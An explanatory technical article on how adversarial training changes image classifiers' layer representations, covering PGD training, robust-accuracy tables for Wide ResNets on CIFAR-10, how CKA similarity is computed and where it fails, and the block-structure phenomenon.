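# How adversarial training changes the representations that neural networks learn, layer by layer

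## Adversarial training and its costs

Adversarial training makes neural networks, chiefly image classifiers, more resistant to small input changes designed to cause errors. Anyone with access to an ordinary classifier's weights can usually make it mistake a dog for a truck by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training generates such images throughout training and adjusts the network to classify them correctly. The resulting networks are only partly protected, and they make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered images.

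Researchers have mostly judged adversarial training by how many images a network classifies correctly with and without an attack. Some have also studied how it changes the network's layers. In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) compared networks trained the ordinary way (standard networks) with adversarially trained ones (robust networks) layer by layer. They reported that the layers of a robust network resemble one another far more than those of a standard network do, and that overfitting, where a network fits its training images at the expense of new ones, shows up mainly in the deeper layers.

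### Layers, units and stages

An image classifier of this type is a chain of simple operations called layers. Each layer transforms an array of numbers and passes the result, its activations, to the next. The main operation is the convolution, which slides small grids of weights (3×3 here) across the array and computes a weighted sum at every position. Each grid produces one map of the image, called a channel, and a single convolution has many grids. Between convolutions, batch normalisation rescales the activations to a steady range, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network assigns little probability to the correct label.

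Much of the work of Cianfarani and colleagues concerns Wide ResNets, a design that Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, introduced. The dataset is CIFAR-10: 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes. The repeating part of a Wide ResNet is the residual unit, which computes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, W_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the input to unit $l$, and $F$ is two 3×3 convolutions with weights $W_l$, with batch normalisation and a ReLU before each. The unit adds the output of $F$ to its own input, so the input passes through almost unchanged when $F$ produces values near zero. Zagoruyko and Komodakis considered this a weakness of very deep residual networks, since nothing forces each unit to learn anything and a few units may do most of the useful computation. This may be part of the reason when neighbouring layers look alike.

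In the name WRN-28-10, 28 is the number of convolutional layers, and 10 means that the network's units have ten times as many channels as those of the original, thin residual network. The units form three stages. The first stage has 160 channels with 32×32 maps, the second has 320 with 16×16 maps, and the third has 640 with 8×8 maps. The network then averages each channel to one number, and a final layer turns those numbers into ten class scores. *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) gives the depth as six times the number of units per stage, plus four, so a depth of 28 means four units in each stage and twelve in all. Those twelve units contain 24 of the convolutions. The other four are the network's first convolution and one at the start of each stage that widens the shortcut.

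Zagoruyko and Komodakis call a single unit a "block", while Cianfarani and colleagues use "block" for a whole stage. Calling the latter a "stage" avoids confusion. Cianfarani and colleagues also counted every convolution, normalisation, ReLU and pooling step as a separate layer, so their plots for a network with 28 convolutions show about 80 layers.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately perturbed so that the network misclassifies it. The attacker takes a clean input $x$ with label $y$ and adds a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss as high as possible. The perturbation has to be limited, or the attacker could swap in a picture of something else. Ideally it would be imperceptible, but Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) observed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that this is hard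 to define in a testable way. Researchers therefore fix a set of allowed perturbations, called the threat model, in advance.

The usual threat model for CIFAR-10 sets a perturbation budget, written ε, of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value in the image. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in the image by up to 8 levels each. An ℓ2 limit instead caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

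Other threat models have little to do with pixel distances. Cianfarani and colleagues also trained networks against noise in the JPEG encoding of an image, patterned noise from a Gabor filter and simulated snow. They then tested each network on the type of attack it had trained on. Robust test accuracy, the share of attacked test images that the network still classifies correctly, means very little without a stated threat model. It was 46.3% for ℓ∞, 45.8% for ℓ2, 45.5% for JPEG, 67.4% for snow and 92.5% for Gabor noise.

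Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack. A weak attack misses perturbations that a better one would find, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one.

### The min-max objective and one step of PGD

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

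$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $n$ the number of training images, $x_i$ and $y_i$ an image and its label, and $S$ the threat model. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the worst allowed perturbation of each image given the current weights. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under those perturbations. A solution with a loss close to zero would be a guarantee against every attack within the threat model. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of this size, so trainers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD).

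One training step works as follows. The trainer takes a batch of images and adds a random perturbation to each, within the budget, so that the attack starts near the image but not exactly on it. The next quantity is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values (not the weights, as in ordinary training). Its sign shows, for each value, which direction raises the loss. The attack moves every value by a fixed amount α in that direction. Any value that has strayed further than ε from the original then goes back to the edge of the allowed range, which is the projection in the method's name. In the notation of Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, slightly condensed:

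$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(t)},\, y)\right)$$

Suppose the budget is 8 levels, the step is 2, and some red value in the original image is 120. The random start puts it at 125. If the gradient stays positive, the first step takes it to 127 and the second to 129. That is one level too far, so the projection returns it to 128.

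Cianfarani and colleagues repeated this attack step ten times per image during training. The weights change only after these steps, when the trainer runs the perturbed images through the network with their original labels and takes an ordinary gradient step. The attack on the next batch is then computed against the new weights. Ten attack steps require ten extra forward and backward passes for every weight update. This extra computation led Cianfarani and colleagues to use ImageNette and ImageWoof, two subsets of the large ImageNet collection, rather than all of it.

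Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD approximates the worst-case perturbation by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at many different perturbations but reached similar losses, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The similar losses are good evidence that the approximation is close, though they can't rule out a rare and much more damaging perturbation that gradient steps seldom reach.

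TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses a loss with two terms. The first penalizes wrong predictions on the clean image, and the second penalizes any difference between the predictions on the clean image and on its perturbed copy. A tuning parameter sets the balance between them. The objective of Mądry and colleagues contains only the loss on the perturbed image.

### The price in accuracy

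Cianfarani and colleagues compare a standard and a robust WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 in their main table. Their default perturbation budget for this dataset was 8/255 under the ℓ∞ threat model.

| Measure | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, training images | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Clean accuracy, test images | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Clean gap, in points | 5.1 | 12.4 |
| Robust accuracy, training images | 0.0% | 98.2% |
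| Robust accuracy, test images | 0.0% | 44.2% |
| Robust gap, in points | 0.0 | 54.0 |

The robust network's accuracy on clean test images is 7.3 percentage points lower than the standard network's. Both networks classify every clean training image correctly, so the gap appears only on new images, and there is more than one proposed explanation for it. In exchange, the robust network reaches a robust test accuracy of 44.2%, compared with 0% for the standard network.

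The other drawback is the 54-point gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. The network withstands the attack on nearly every training image but on fewer than half of the test images, so much of its resistance is specific to the images it trained on. Some of the gap comes from robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training that Rice and colleagues documented.

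Zhang and colleagues split robust error into clean error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across a decision boundary. The robust network has a robust test error of 55.8% and a clean test error of 12.4%, so its boundary error is about 43.4%, or some 4,300 of the 10,000 test images.

Other tables in the same paper have slightly different values for the same architecture and budget, possibly because they come from separate training runs. The ℓ∞ network has 86.36% clean and 46.34% robust test accuracy in the appendix comparison of threat models, but 87.59% and 48.89% in the appendix comparison of network widths. A difference of four or five points in robust accuracy is therefore only worth interpreting when both figures come from the same table.

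In the width comparison, a standard WRN-28-1 reaches 99.7% clean accuracy on its training images, while its robust counterpart reaches only 50.9% robust accuracy in training and 42.9% at test. Making the robust network ten times wider raises its robust training accuracy to 98.9%, but its robust test accuracy rises only six points, to 48.9%. This is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' earlier finding that resisting strong attacks takes a much larger network than classifying clean images does. The extra width here mostly improves the fit to the training images.

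Accuracies have since improved considerably. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust networks with AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that the paper *RobustBench* describes as a better test than most original publications had used. The WRN-34-10 of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy on the leaderboard, close to the figures for the network in the table above. In April 2026, the top entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. That network is a much larger WRN-94-16, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The best plain WRN-28-10, trained with 20 million synthetic images, had 92.16% and 67.73%. The list has no entries from after 2024.

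The standard WRN-28-10 on the leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy, so for this architecture the clean cost is down to less than three points. A fairer comparison would give the standard network the synthetic images too. Across the field the cost is larger. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, matched 96 robust CIFAR-10 models from the same ℓ∞ leaderboard with standard networks of the same or a related architecture and found an average clean deficit of 7.59 points. The ten most robust models averaged 93.65% on clean images, against 99.5% for the best standard classifier of any design. (Bunzel ranks a different model first, at 75.28% under AutoAttack, but another attack brings that one down to 73.10%.)

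All of these figures measure the output of the last layer. The fall in accuracy from 94.9% to 87.6% could come from slight changes in all 80 or so layers or from large changes in a few near the end. We also cannot tell from the 54-point gap where in the network the fitting to training images takes place. To learn which layers adversarial training changed, and how, we have to compare the activations at each layer.

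## Measuring the similarity of two layers with CKA

Neurons in two layers have no natural one-to-one correspondence, so we can't compare the layers simply by pairing up neurons and checking whether each pair responds to the same images. Training starts from random weights, so two networks that both learn to detect vertical edges may do so in different channels, such as 12 and 87. Swapping two channels, together with the weights that connect them to the rest of the network, leaves every output the same. A layer may also spread one feature over several neurons, as *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) points out, and then no single neuron has a counterpart. Layers also differ in size. If every value in every channel map counts as a neuron, a layer in the first stage of a WRN-28-10 has 163,840 neurons and one in the third stage has 40,960.

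Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoided the problem by comparing images instead of neurons. For each layer, they computed how similar the activations are for every pair of images, then compared the resulting tables between layers. The tables for any two layers have the same size and order because they cover the same images. They scored the comparison with centred kernel alignment (CKA), an index that already existed in machine learning.

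### From activations to a score

The first step in computing CKA is to run $n$ images through the network and record the activations of the two layers in matrices $X$ and $Y$, each with one row per image and one column per neuron. Both matrices have $n$ rows, but they may have different numbers of columns.

The next step subtracts each column's mean, so that a neuron that is equally active for every image contributes nothing. In matrix form this means multiplying by the centring matrix

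$$H = I_n - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $I_n$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. The 2022 preprint by Cianfarani and colleagues omits the $1/n$. As printed, their matrix would turn a constant column into a multiple of itself instead of into zeros. This is probably just a misprint, and the linear formula they give next does not use $H$ and is correct.

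With both matrices centred, $XX^\top$ contains the similarity between each pair of images in the first layer. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the centred activations for images $i$ and $j$. The entry is large when the two images push the same neurons above or below their averages, and negative when they push them in opposite directions. $YY^\top$ contains the corresponding similarities for the second layer.

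To compare the tables, one multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. Kornblith and colleagues show that the sum equals $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$, where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The same number therefore also measures how strongly the neurons of one layer vary together with those of the other, over all possible pairs. Dividing by the size of each table gives linear CKA:

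$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 when no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other, and 1 when the two layers arrange the images identically apart from rotation and scale. Other similarity functions, called kernels, can replace the dot product. Kornblith and colleagues found that a common nonlinear kernel gave similar results in most of their experiments, and nearly all later work uses the linear version.

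To study a whole network, researchers compute the CKA score for every pair of layers and draw the results as a heatmap. A network with 80 layers has 3,160 different pairs.

### A worked example

Take four images and two layers with two neurons each:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} a & 1\\ a & -1\\ -a & 1\\ -a & -1\end{pmatrix} \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} a & 1\\ a & -1\\ -a & -1\\ -a & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

All columns already have a mean of zero. The first neuron is the same in both layers and separates images 1 and 2 from images 3 and 4, with a strength of $a$. The second neurons have zero correlation, because the one in $X$ separates images 1 and 3 from images 2 and 4, while the one in $Y$ separates images 1 and 4 from images 2 and 3.

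The products are small enough to work out by hand. $Y^\top X$ has $4a^2$ in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is $16a^4$. $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ both have $4a^2$ and $4$ on the diagonal, which makes the denominator $16a^4+16$. The result is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{a^4}{a^4+1}$$

At $a=1$ the score is 0.50, a sensible value for two layers that share one of their two features. It rises to 0.94 at $a=2$ and 0.99 at $a=3$, although the second features are still unrelated. At $a=3$ the shared feature has 90% of the variance and almost 99% of the weight in the score. Two layers can therefore score close to 1 if they share a high-variance direction, even when they have nothing else in common.

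The same thing happens in layers of any size. A principal component is a direction in which the activations vary, and the components of a layer are ranked from the largest variance to the smallest. Nguyen and colleagues write linear CKA as

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

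where $u_X^i$ gives the positions of the images along component $i$ of $X$, scaled to length one, and $\lambda_X^i$ is proportional to the variance along that component. Each pair of components counts in proportion to the product of its variances. If one component has nearly all the variance in both layers, as happens in some large trained networks, CKA only measures whether those two components line up.

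### Changes that leave the score the same

Rotating or reflecting a layer's activations, which includes reordering its neurons, does not change CKA, because the dot products between the images' activations stay the same. Multiplying all activations by the same positive number does not change CKA either, because the denominator cancels it.

CKA is not invariant to all invertible linear transformations, although arguably it should be, since the next layer can undo any of them by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues rejected this invariance for a practical reason. They proved that a score with this property cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are images, provided the activations for different images are linearly independent. Such a score would be useless for the early layers of a WRN-28-10, which have 163,840 neurons, on a test set of 10,000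 images. Kornblith and colleagues also argued that the scale of a direction matters in training, since gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first.

The drawback is that CKA can change when the network's function does not. Raising $a$ in the example stretches one neuron, and the next layer could cancel this by shrinking the matching weights. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features alone can drive the CKA between two networks' representations toward zero while the networks still compute the same function.

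### Estimating CKA in minibatches

Storing the activations of one first-stage layer for all 10,000 test images takes about 6.6 gigabytes at four bytes per value, and a heatmap needs every layer. Nguyen and colleagues therefore split the images into minibatches. For each batch they compute the overlap between the two centred tables, a quantity called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). They average over $k$ batches before dividing:

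$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}} = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_i, L_i)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_i, K_i)}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{HSIC}_1(L_i, L_i)}}$$

Here $K_i$ and $L_i$ are the similarity tables of the two layers for batch $i$. The subscript 1 marks a version of HSIC that leaves out each image's similarity to itself and corrects for the small number of images in a batch. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the value computed with the whole dataset as a single batch. They used batches of 256 images and went through the test set ten times. Cianfarani and colleagues used batches of 1,024 and three passes.

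The correction matters a great deal when neurons far outnumber images, because uncorrected CKA then approaches 1 even for unrelated random matrices. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites earlier work by Thompson and colleagues on this problem. For two independent random matrices with $n$ rows (images) and $p$ columns (neurons), the uncorrected score is roughly $p/(p+n)$, which is 0.99 for 163,840 neurons and 1,024 images. Real activations vary in far fewer directions than random numbers do, so the inflation would be smaller, but it would still differ from layer to layer.

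Cianfarani and colleagues call their estimate of CKA unbiased, but only the averages in its numerator and denominator are unbiased, since the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) states that CKA has no unbiased estimator. With thousands of images, the remaining error is probably small compared with the differences between Cianfarani and colleagues' heatmaps.

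### Four other measures

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the principal components that explain a fixed share of each layer's variance. It then finds the pairs of directions, one from each layer, that correlate most strongly, and averages their correlations. Every direction it keeps counts equally, so it can detect a mismatch in a low-variance direction that barely affects CKA. In the four-image example at $a=3$, SVCCA gives 0.50 with a 99% variance threshold and 1 with an 80% threshold, which drops the second feature.

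Orthogonal Procrustes centres both layers' activations and scales them to the same overall size, then rotates one set to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. It is more sensitive than CKA to differences in components of moderate variance. In the example at $a=3$, the squared Procrustes distance is 10% of its maximum, while CKA is only 1.2% below a perfect score. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) gives the mathematical reason. When a single component changes, CKA depends on the square of its variance, while a close relative of Procrustes depends on the variance itself.

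Nearest-neighbour Jaccard similarity finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each image in both layers, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across the two layers, and averages over all images. It detects local reshuffling that leaves the overall layout, and so CKA, almost unchanged, but it misses some changes that affect CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains that neighbour overlap depends only on the order of the distances, so it stays the same when a distortion stretches large distances more than small ones. The result can also depend strongly on $k$. For the four images at $a=3$, the similarity is 1 with one neighbour and 1/3 with two.

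Representation topology divergence (RTD) compares the shapes that the images form in each layer, such as separate clusters or loops, and adds up the differences. It can detect when a cluster has split in two, even if the split involves little variance. RTD has no fixed scale, so a single value is hard to interpret.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared robust networks with one another using CKA, Procrustes, Jaccard similarity and RTD. For any one dataset, the four measures mostly showed the same trend in similarity as robustness increased, though some gave lower absolute similarity than earlier work had found with CKA.

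### Deleted principal components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a representation is useful for and ignore other changes. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, one at a time, starting with the smallest. To see how much useful information was left, they trained a probe, a linear classifier, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detectable once the measured difference exceeded the usual difference between two BERT models trained from different random starting points.

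| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50%, so by the time CKA detected the damage, the probe had lost more than half of its accuracy above chance. Projection-weighted CCA, which is related to SVCCA but gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activations, detected the damage much earlier. Its flaw was that it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random initializations than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

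CKA did better when Ding and colleagues compared layers at different depths. They tested whether the measured distance between two representations rises with the difference in their probe accuracy. For BERT layers, the rank correlations on two tasks were 0.88 and 0.91 with CKA, and 0.86 and 0.89 with Procrustes. For small residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.37 with CKA, again similar to Procrustes. They did not repeat the deletion experiment on image networks, but they found that neither measure could predict differences in accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The correlations were 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes.

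### Manipulating the score

The work of Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, concerns errors in both directions. Their main theorem starts from a layer's activations $X$ and an exact copy. In the copy, they leave a subset $S$ of the images in place and move all the others by a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

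$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\left\|\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\right\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\left[\|x\|^2\right]}\cdot\sqrt{\dim_{PR}(X)}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of images in $S$ (up to one half) and $\dim_{PR}$ estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use. The limit is usually well below 1. But if the weights of the next layer are orthogonal to the direction of the shift, the shift has no effect at all on the network's output.

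The theorem also covers a single outlier. With 10,000 images, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is about 0.0001, so one image that lies far from the rest in only one layer can bring CKA close to zero. An outlier that both layers share raises CKA, because it creates a common direction of high variance. Davari and colleagues also show that the shift can preserve both the boundary between two classes and the margin around it. The same linear classifier then works equally well on both representations, even if their CKA is low.

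In experiments, they used an optimization procedure to push CKA values up or down with little change in how the networks behaved. A high or low score alone therefore does not establish whether two layers work alike. The experiments do not show that ordinary training produces misleading scores, since ordinary training does not reward a particular CKA value. The outliers are a more practical concern because they occur without deliberate manipulation. Noise can also distort CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) includes a derivation in which strong, irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical representations lowers the CKA between them.

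### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two photographs with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the first few layers of any network, trained or not. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* that this can inflate CKA. They made two useless networks by adding large random numbers to all the weights of a trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. On 20 images from CIFAR-10, the first layers of these two networks had a CKA of 0.99. The trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which should have much more in common, had a CKA of only 0.95.

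Their correction computes a table of similarities between the raw images and uses linear regression to subtract its contribution from each layer's table before calculating CKA. This lowered the CKA of the random pair to 0.43 and that of the trained pair to 0.72, so the trained pair scored higher, as one would expect. Part of the original 0.99 may be the small-sample inflation described above, because the comparison used so few images and the uncorrected form of HSIC.

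Cui and colleagues found stronger evidence in a larger experiment. They compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. When they made the random networks by adding noise, 94% of the trained pairs scored clearly higher under CKA in the second of eight blocks of layers, and none did from the third block on. With the corrected score, all of them did up to the fourth block, but at most 4% did after that, so the correction helps mainly in the shallower half of the network.

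In a CKA heatmap of a single network, layers can look similar simply because they all preserve which input images resemble each other. Residual units make this easy because they carry their input forward. Whether to subtract the similarity inherited from the input depends on the research question. A deep layer may really still arrange images by their pixels, but this doesn't show that it has learned the same features as its neighbours.

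### Choosing a measure

"CKA" can refer to several scores. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) compares versions that differ in the kernel, the HSIC estimator and the final scoring step. These versions give different values on the same ten pairs of synthetic datasets, so CKA values from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same kernel, estimator and scoring step.

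*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of similarity measures, testing 24 of them on graph, language and image data. Each of its six tests uses representations that should differ in a known way, for instance because some networks were trained on correct labels and others on random ones. No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while Jaccard similarity ranked first for vision. *ReSi* recommends choosing a measure for the task at hand, since researchers often pick one without much justification.

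For cross-layer heatmaps, the overall vision ranking is less useful than the test of layer distance, which checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart. These are the benchmark's results for a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, where higher is better:

| Measure | Tracks differences in output | Separates levels of training augmentation | Tracks distance between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
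| CKA | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| SVCCA | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| RTD | −0.18 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The first and last columns are rank correlations, and the middle one is the area under a precision-recall curve. CKA is a defensible choice for this purpose, and clearly better than Jaccard similarity at tracking distance between layers. However, only the layer test, out of the six, uses layers other than the last hidden one, and none of the tests uses adversarially trained networks.

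Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* that two layers can have a high CKA while containing different features, and can share features without a high CKA. They instead train sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a layer's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They check whether a feature from one layer responds to the same images as a feature in another. This comes closer to testing whether two layers do the same work, though the features an autoencoder finds can change from one training run to the next.

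### Whether the deletion result affects the study of robust networks

Cianfarani and colleagues knew of the experiment with deleted components when they chose CKA. They replied that the property it revealed "does not impact the manner in which we use CKA" and added that experiments with other measures had produced similar findings.

The reply has some merit. The studies compare networks of the same architecture using the same score, and they examine how similarity varies with depth, where CKA performs well in both sets of benchmarks. The deletion experiment also used a language model, and image networks may spread useful information over their components differently.

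But the reply is too strong when applied to their main conclusion. CKA is insensitive to small components, which makes its scores too high, and their argument that robust networks lack specialised layers rests on high scores between distant layers. Using the same score for both networks removes the problem only if both spread their variance over the components in a similar way. If adversarial training concentrated the variance in a few directions that all layers share, a robust network would have a brighter heatmap even if its layers otherwise differed as much as those of a standard network. This happens in the four-image example when $a$ increases from 1 to 3.

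Their low scores, such as those between standard and robust networks, are less open to this criticism, although an outlier or noise in one network could still produce them. Agreement with other measures is better evidence than the reply, especially when the other measure gives less weight to the largest components, as Procrustes does. Plotting the share of variance in each layer's first principal component next to the heatmap would be a direct check.

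## Block structure and its disappearance in robust networks

### Reading a layer-by-layer heatmap

A CKA heatmap of one network has the layers along both axes, in order from input to output. The colour of each cell shows the score for one pair of layers, usually from dark for 0 to bright yellow for 1. Cells on the diagonal compare each layer with itself, so they always score 1, and the halves on either side of the diagonal are mirror images. Cells near the diagonal compare neighbouring layers, and cells in the two corners farthest from it compare the first layers with the last. The main feature to look at is how far the bright area extends from the diagonal.

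These invented numbers show three common patterns. Each row gives the similarity between layer 3 of a six-layer network and all six layers.

| Pattern | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Block (layers 3 to 5) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Long-range similarity | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

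In a heatmap of similarity between layers, gradual change produces a bright band along the diagonal. A block, such as layers 3 to 5, produces a bright square with sharp edges because its layers are nearly identical to one another and unlike the rest. Long-range similarity makes almost the whole heatmap bright. A band can look like a row of squares at first glance, so it helps to check the corner of the apparent square farthest from the diagonal. That cell compares the first and last layers of the run, and in a real block it is about as bright as the others.

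A bright square that begins and ends near the borders between stages probably reflects the architecture. In a WRN-28-10, each of the three stages takes up roughly a third of each axis.

### Grids and stages in standard networks

In residual networks, the larger pattern usually has a fine grid on top of it. Kornblith and colleagues found this grid in a 62-layer network, using the CIFAR-10 test images. The grid comes from the residual units, because the sums at the ends of the units all carry the same input forward and resemble one another, but the activations inside the units do not. These two kinds of layer alternate along the axes, so bright and dark cells alternate too.

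Kornblith and colleagues plotted the sums and the interior activations separately to remove the grid. Layers in the same stage were more similar to one another than to layers in other stages. Some of this is expected from the design, since the activations have to change shape between stages.

Kornblith and colleagues also made a heatmap of a network that was too deep. They took a convolutional network without residual connections and repeated its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but further repetition reduced it. In the deepest version, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. They then trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the similar layers contributed little to the classification. The 62-layer residual network had no region of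 this kind.

### Block structure in large networks

Nguyen and colleagues extended this work to many sizes of residual network, training each configuration on CIFAR-10 from ten random starting points. Their deep networks had 32 to 164 layers at the basic width, and their wide networks had 14 to 38 layers with up to ten times as many channels.

The heatmaps of the smaller networks had only the grid. In the larger ones, a big yellow square appeared, mostly in the last two stages, where many consecutive layers had nearly the same representation. Nguyen and colleagues called this the block structure. It appeared in every training run, though its exact size and position varied. Residual connections were not the cause, since the square also appeared in networks from which the researchers had removed them.

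Nguyen and colleagues next kept the architecture fixed and trained it on smaller and smaller shares of the training set, with equal numbers of images from each class. Networks that had been too narrow to develop a block on the full dataset developed one on the reduced dataset. Networks also had to be deeper to develop a block on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10. The block therefore depends on relative capacity, the size of the network relative to the difficulty of its training task.

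Inside the block, the first principal component explained a large share of the variance and pointed in nearly the same direction in every layer, which is enough to keep CKA high. Deleting that component from the activations removed almost all of the block from the heatmap. In networks without a block, the first component explained a much smaller share of the variance, and its similarity across layers barely resembled the CKA heatmap.

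Nguyen and colleagues ran two further tests of what the layers in a block contribute. They trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the image's class. Probe accuracy rose steadily with depth in networks without a block, but hardly improved inside a block. They also removed residual units one at a time from the end of each stage, leaving the shortcuts in place. Removing units from the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy in networks with a block, but lowered it in networks without one. The layers in the block still computed nonlinear functions rather than simply copying their input, since their ReLUs set about as many values to zero as those elsewhere in the network.

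Layers outside the block resembled the corresponding layers of a network trained from a different random start, but layers inside it did not, which was hard to reconcile with the other results. Dozens of layers in one network shared a dominant component that was specific to that network.

### A few images behind the block

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, explained this by measuring how far each test image lay along the first principal component. Most images had small values, but a small group had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. The same images stood out in every layer of the block. Networks without a block had no such group.

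In one 164-layer network, the images in the group all had blue backgrounds, while in a second network with the same architecture but a different random start, they had white ones. The researchers made plain images by copying a single background pixel over the whole frame. In the first network, plain blue images produced larger activations than the photographs had, and plain white ones had much less effect. In the second network, white images had the stronger effect. Each network responded strongly to a simple, common property of the dataset, and that property depended on the training run.

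A few images with large activations can dominate a layer's variance. Suppose 1% of the images have activations that all point in one direction and are 30 times as large as those of the other images. Variance depends on the square of the size, so each of these images counts 900 times as much as an ordinary one, and together they account for about 90% of the layer's variance. Davari and colleagues had shown in theory that an outlier shared by two layers raises the CKA between them, and the same effect occurs here in ordinary training.

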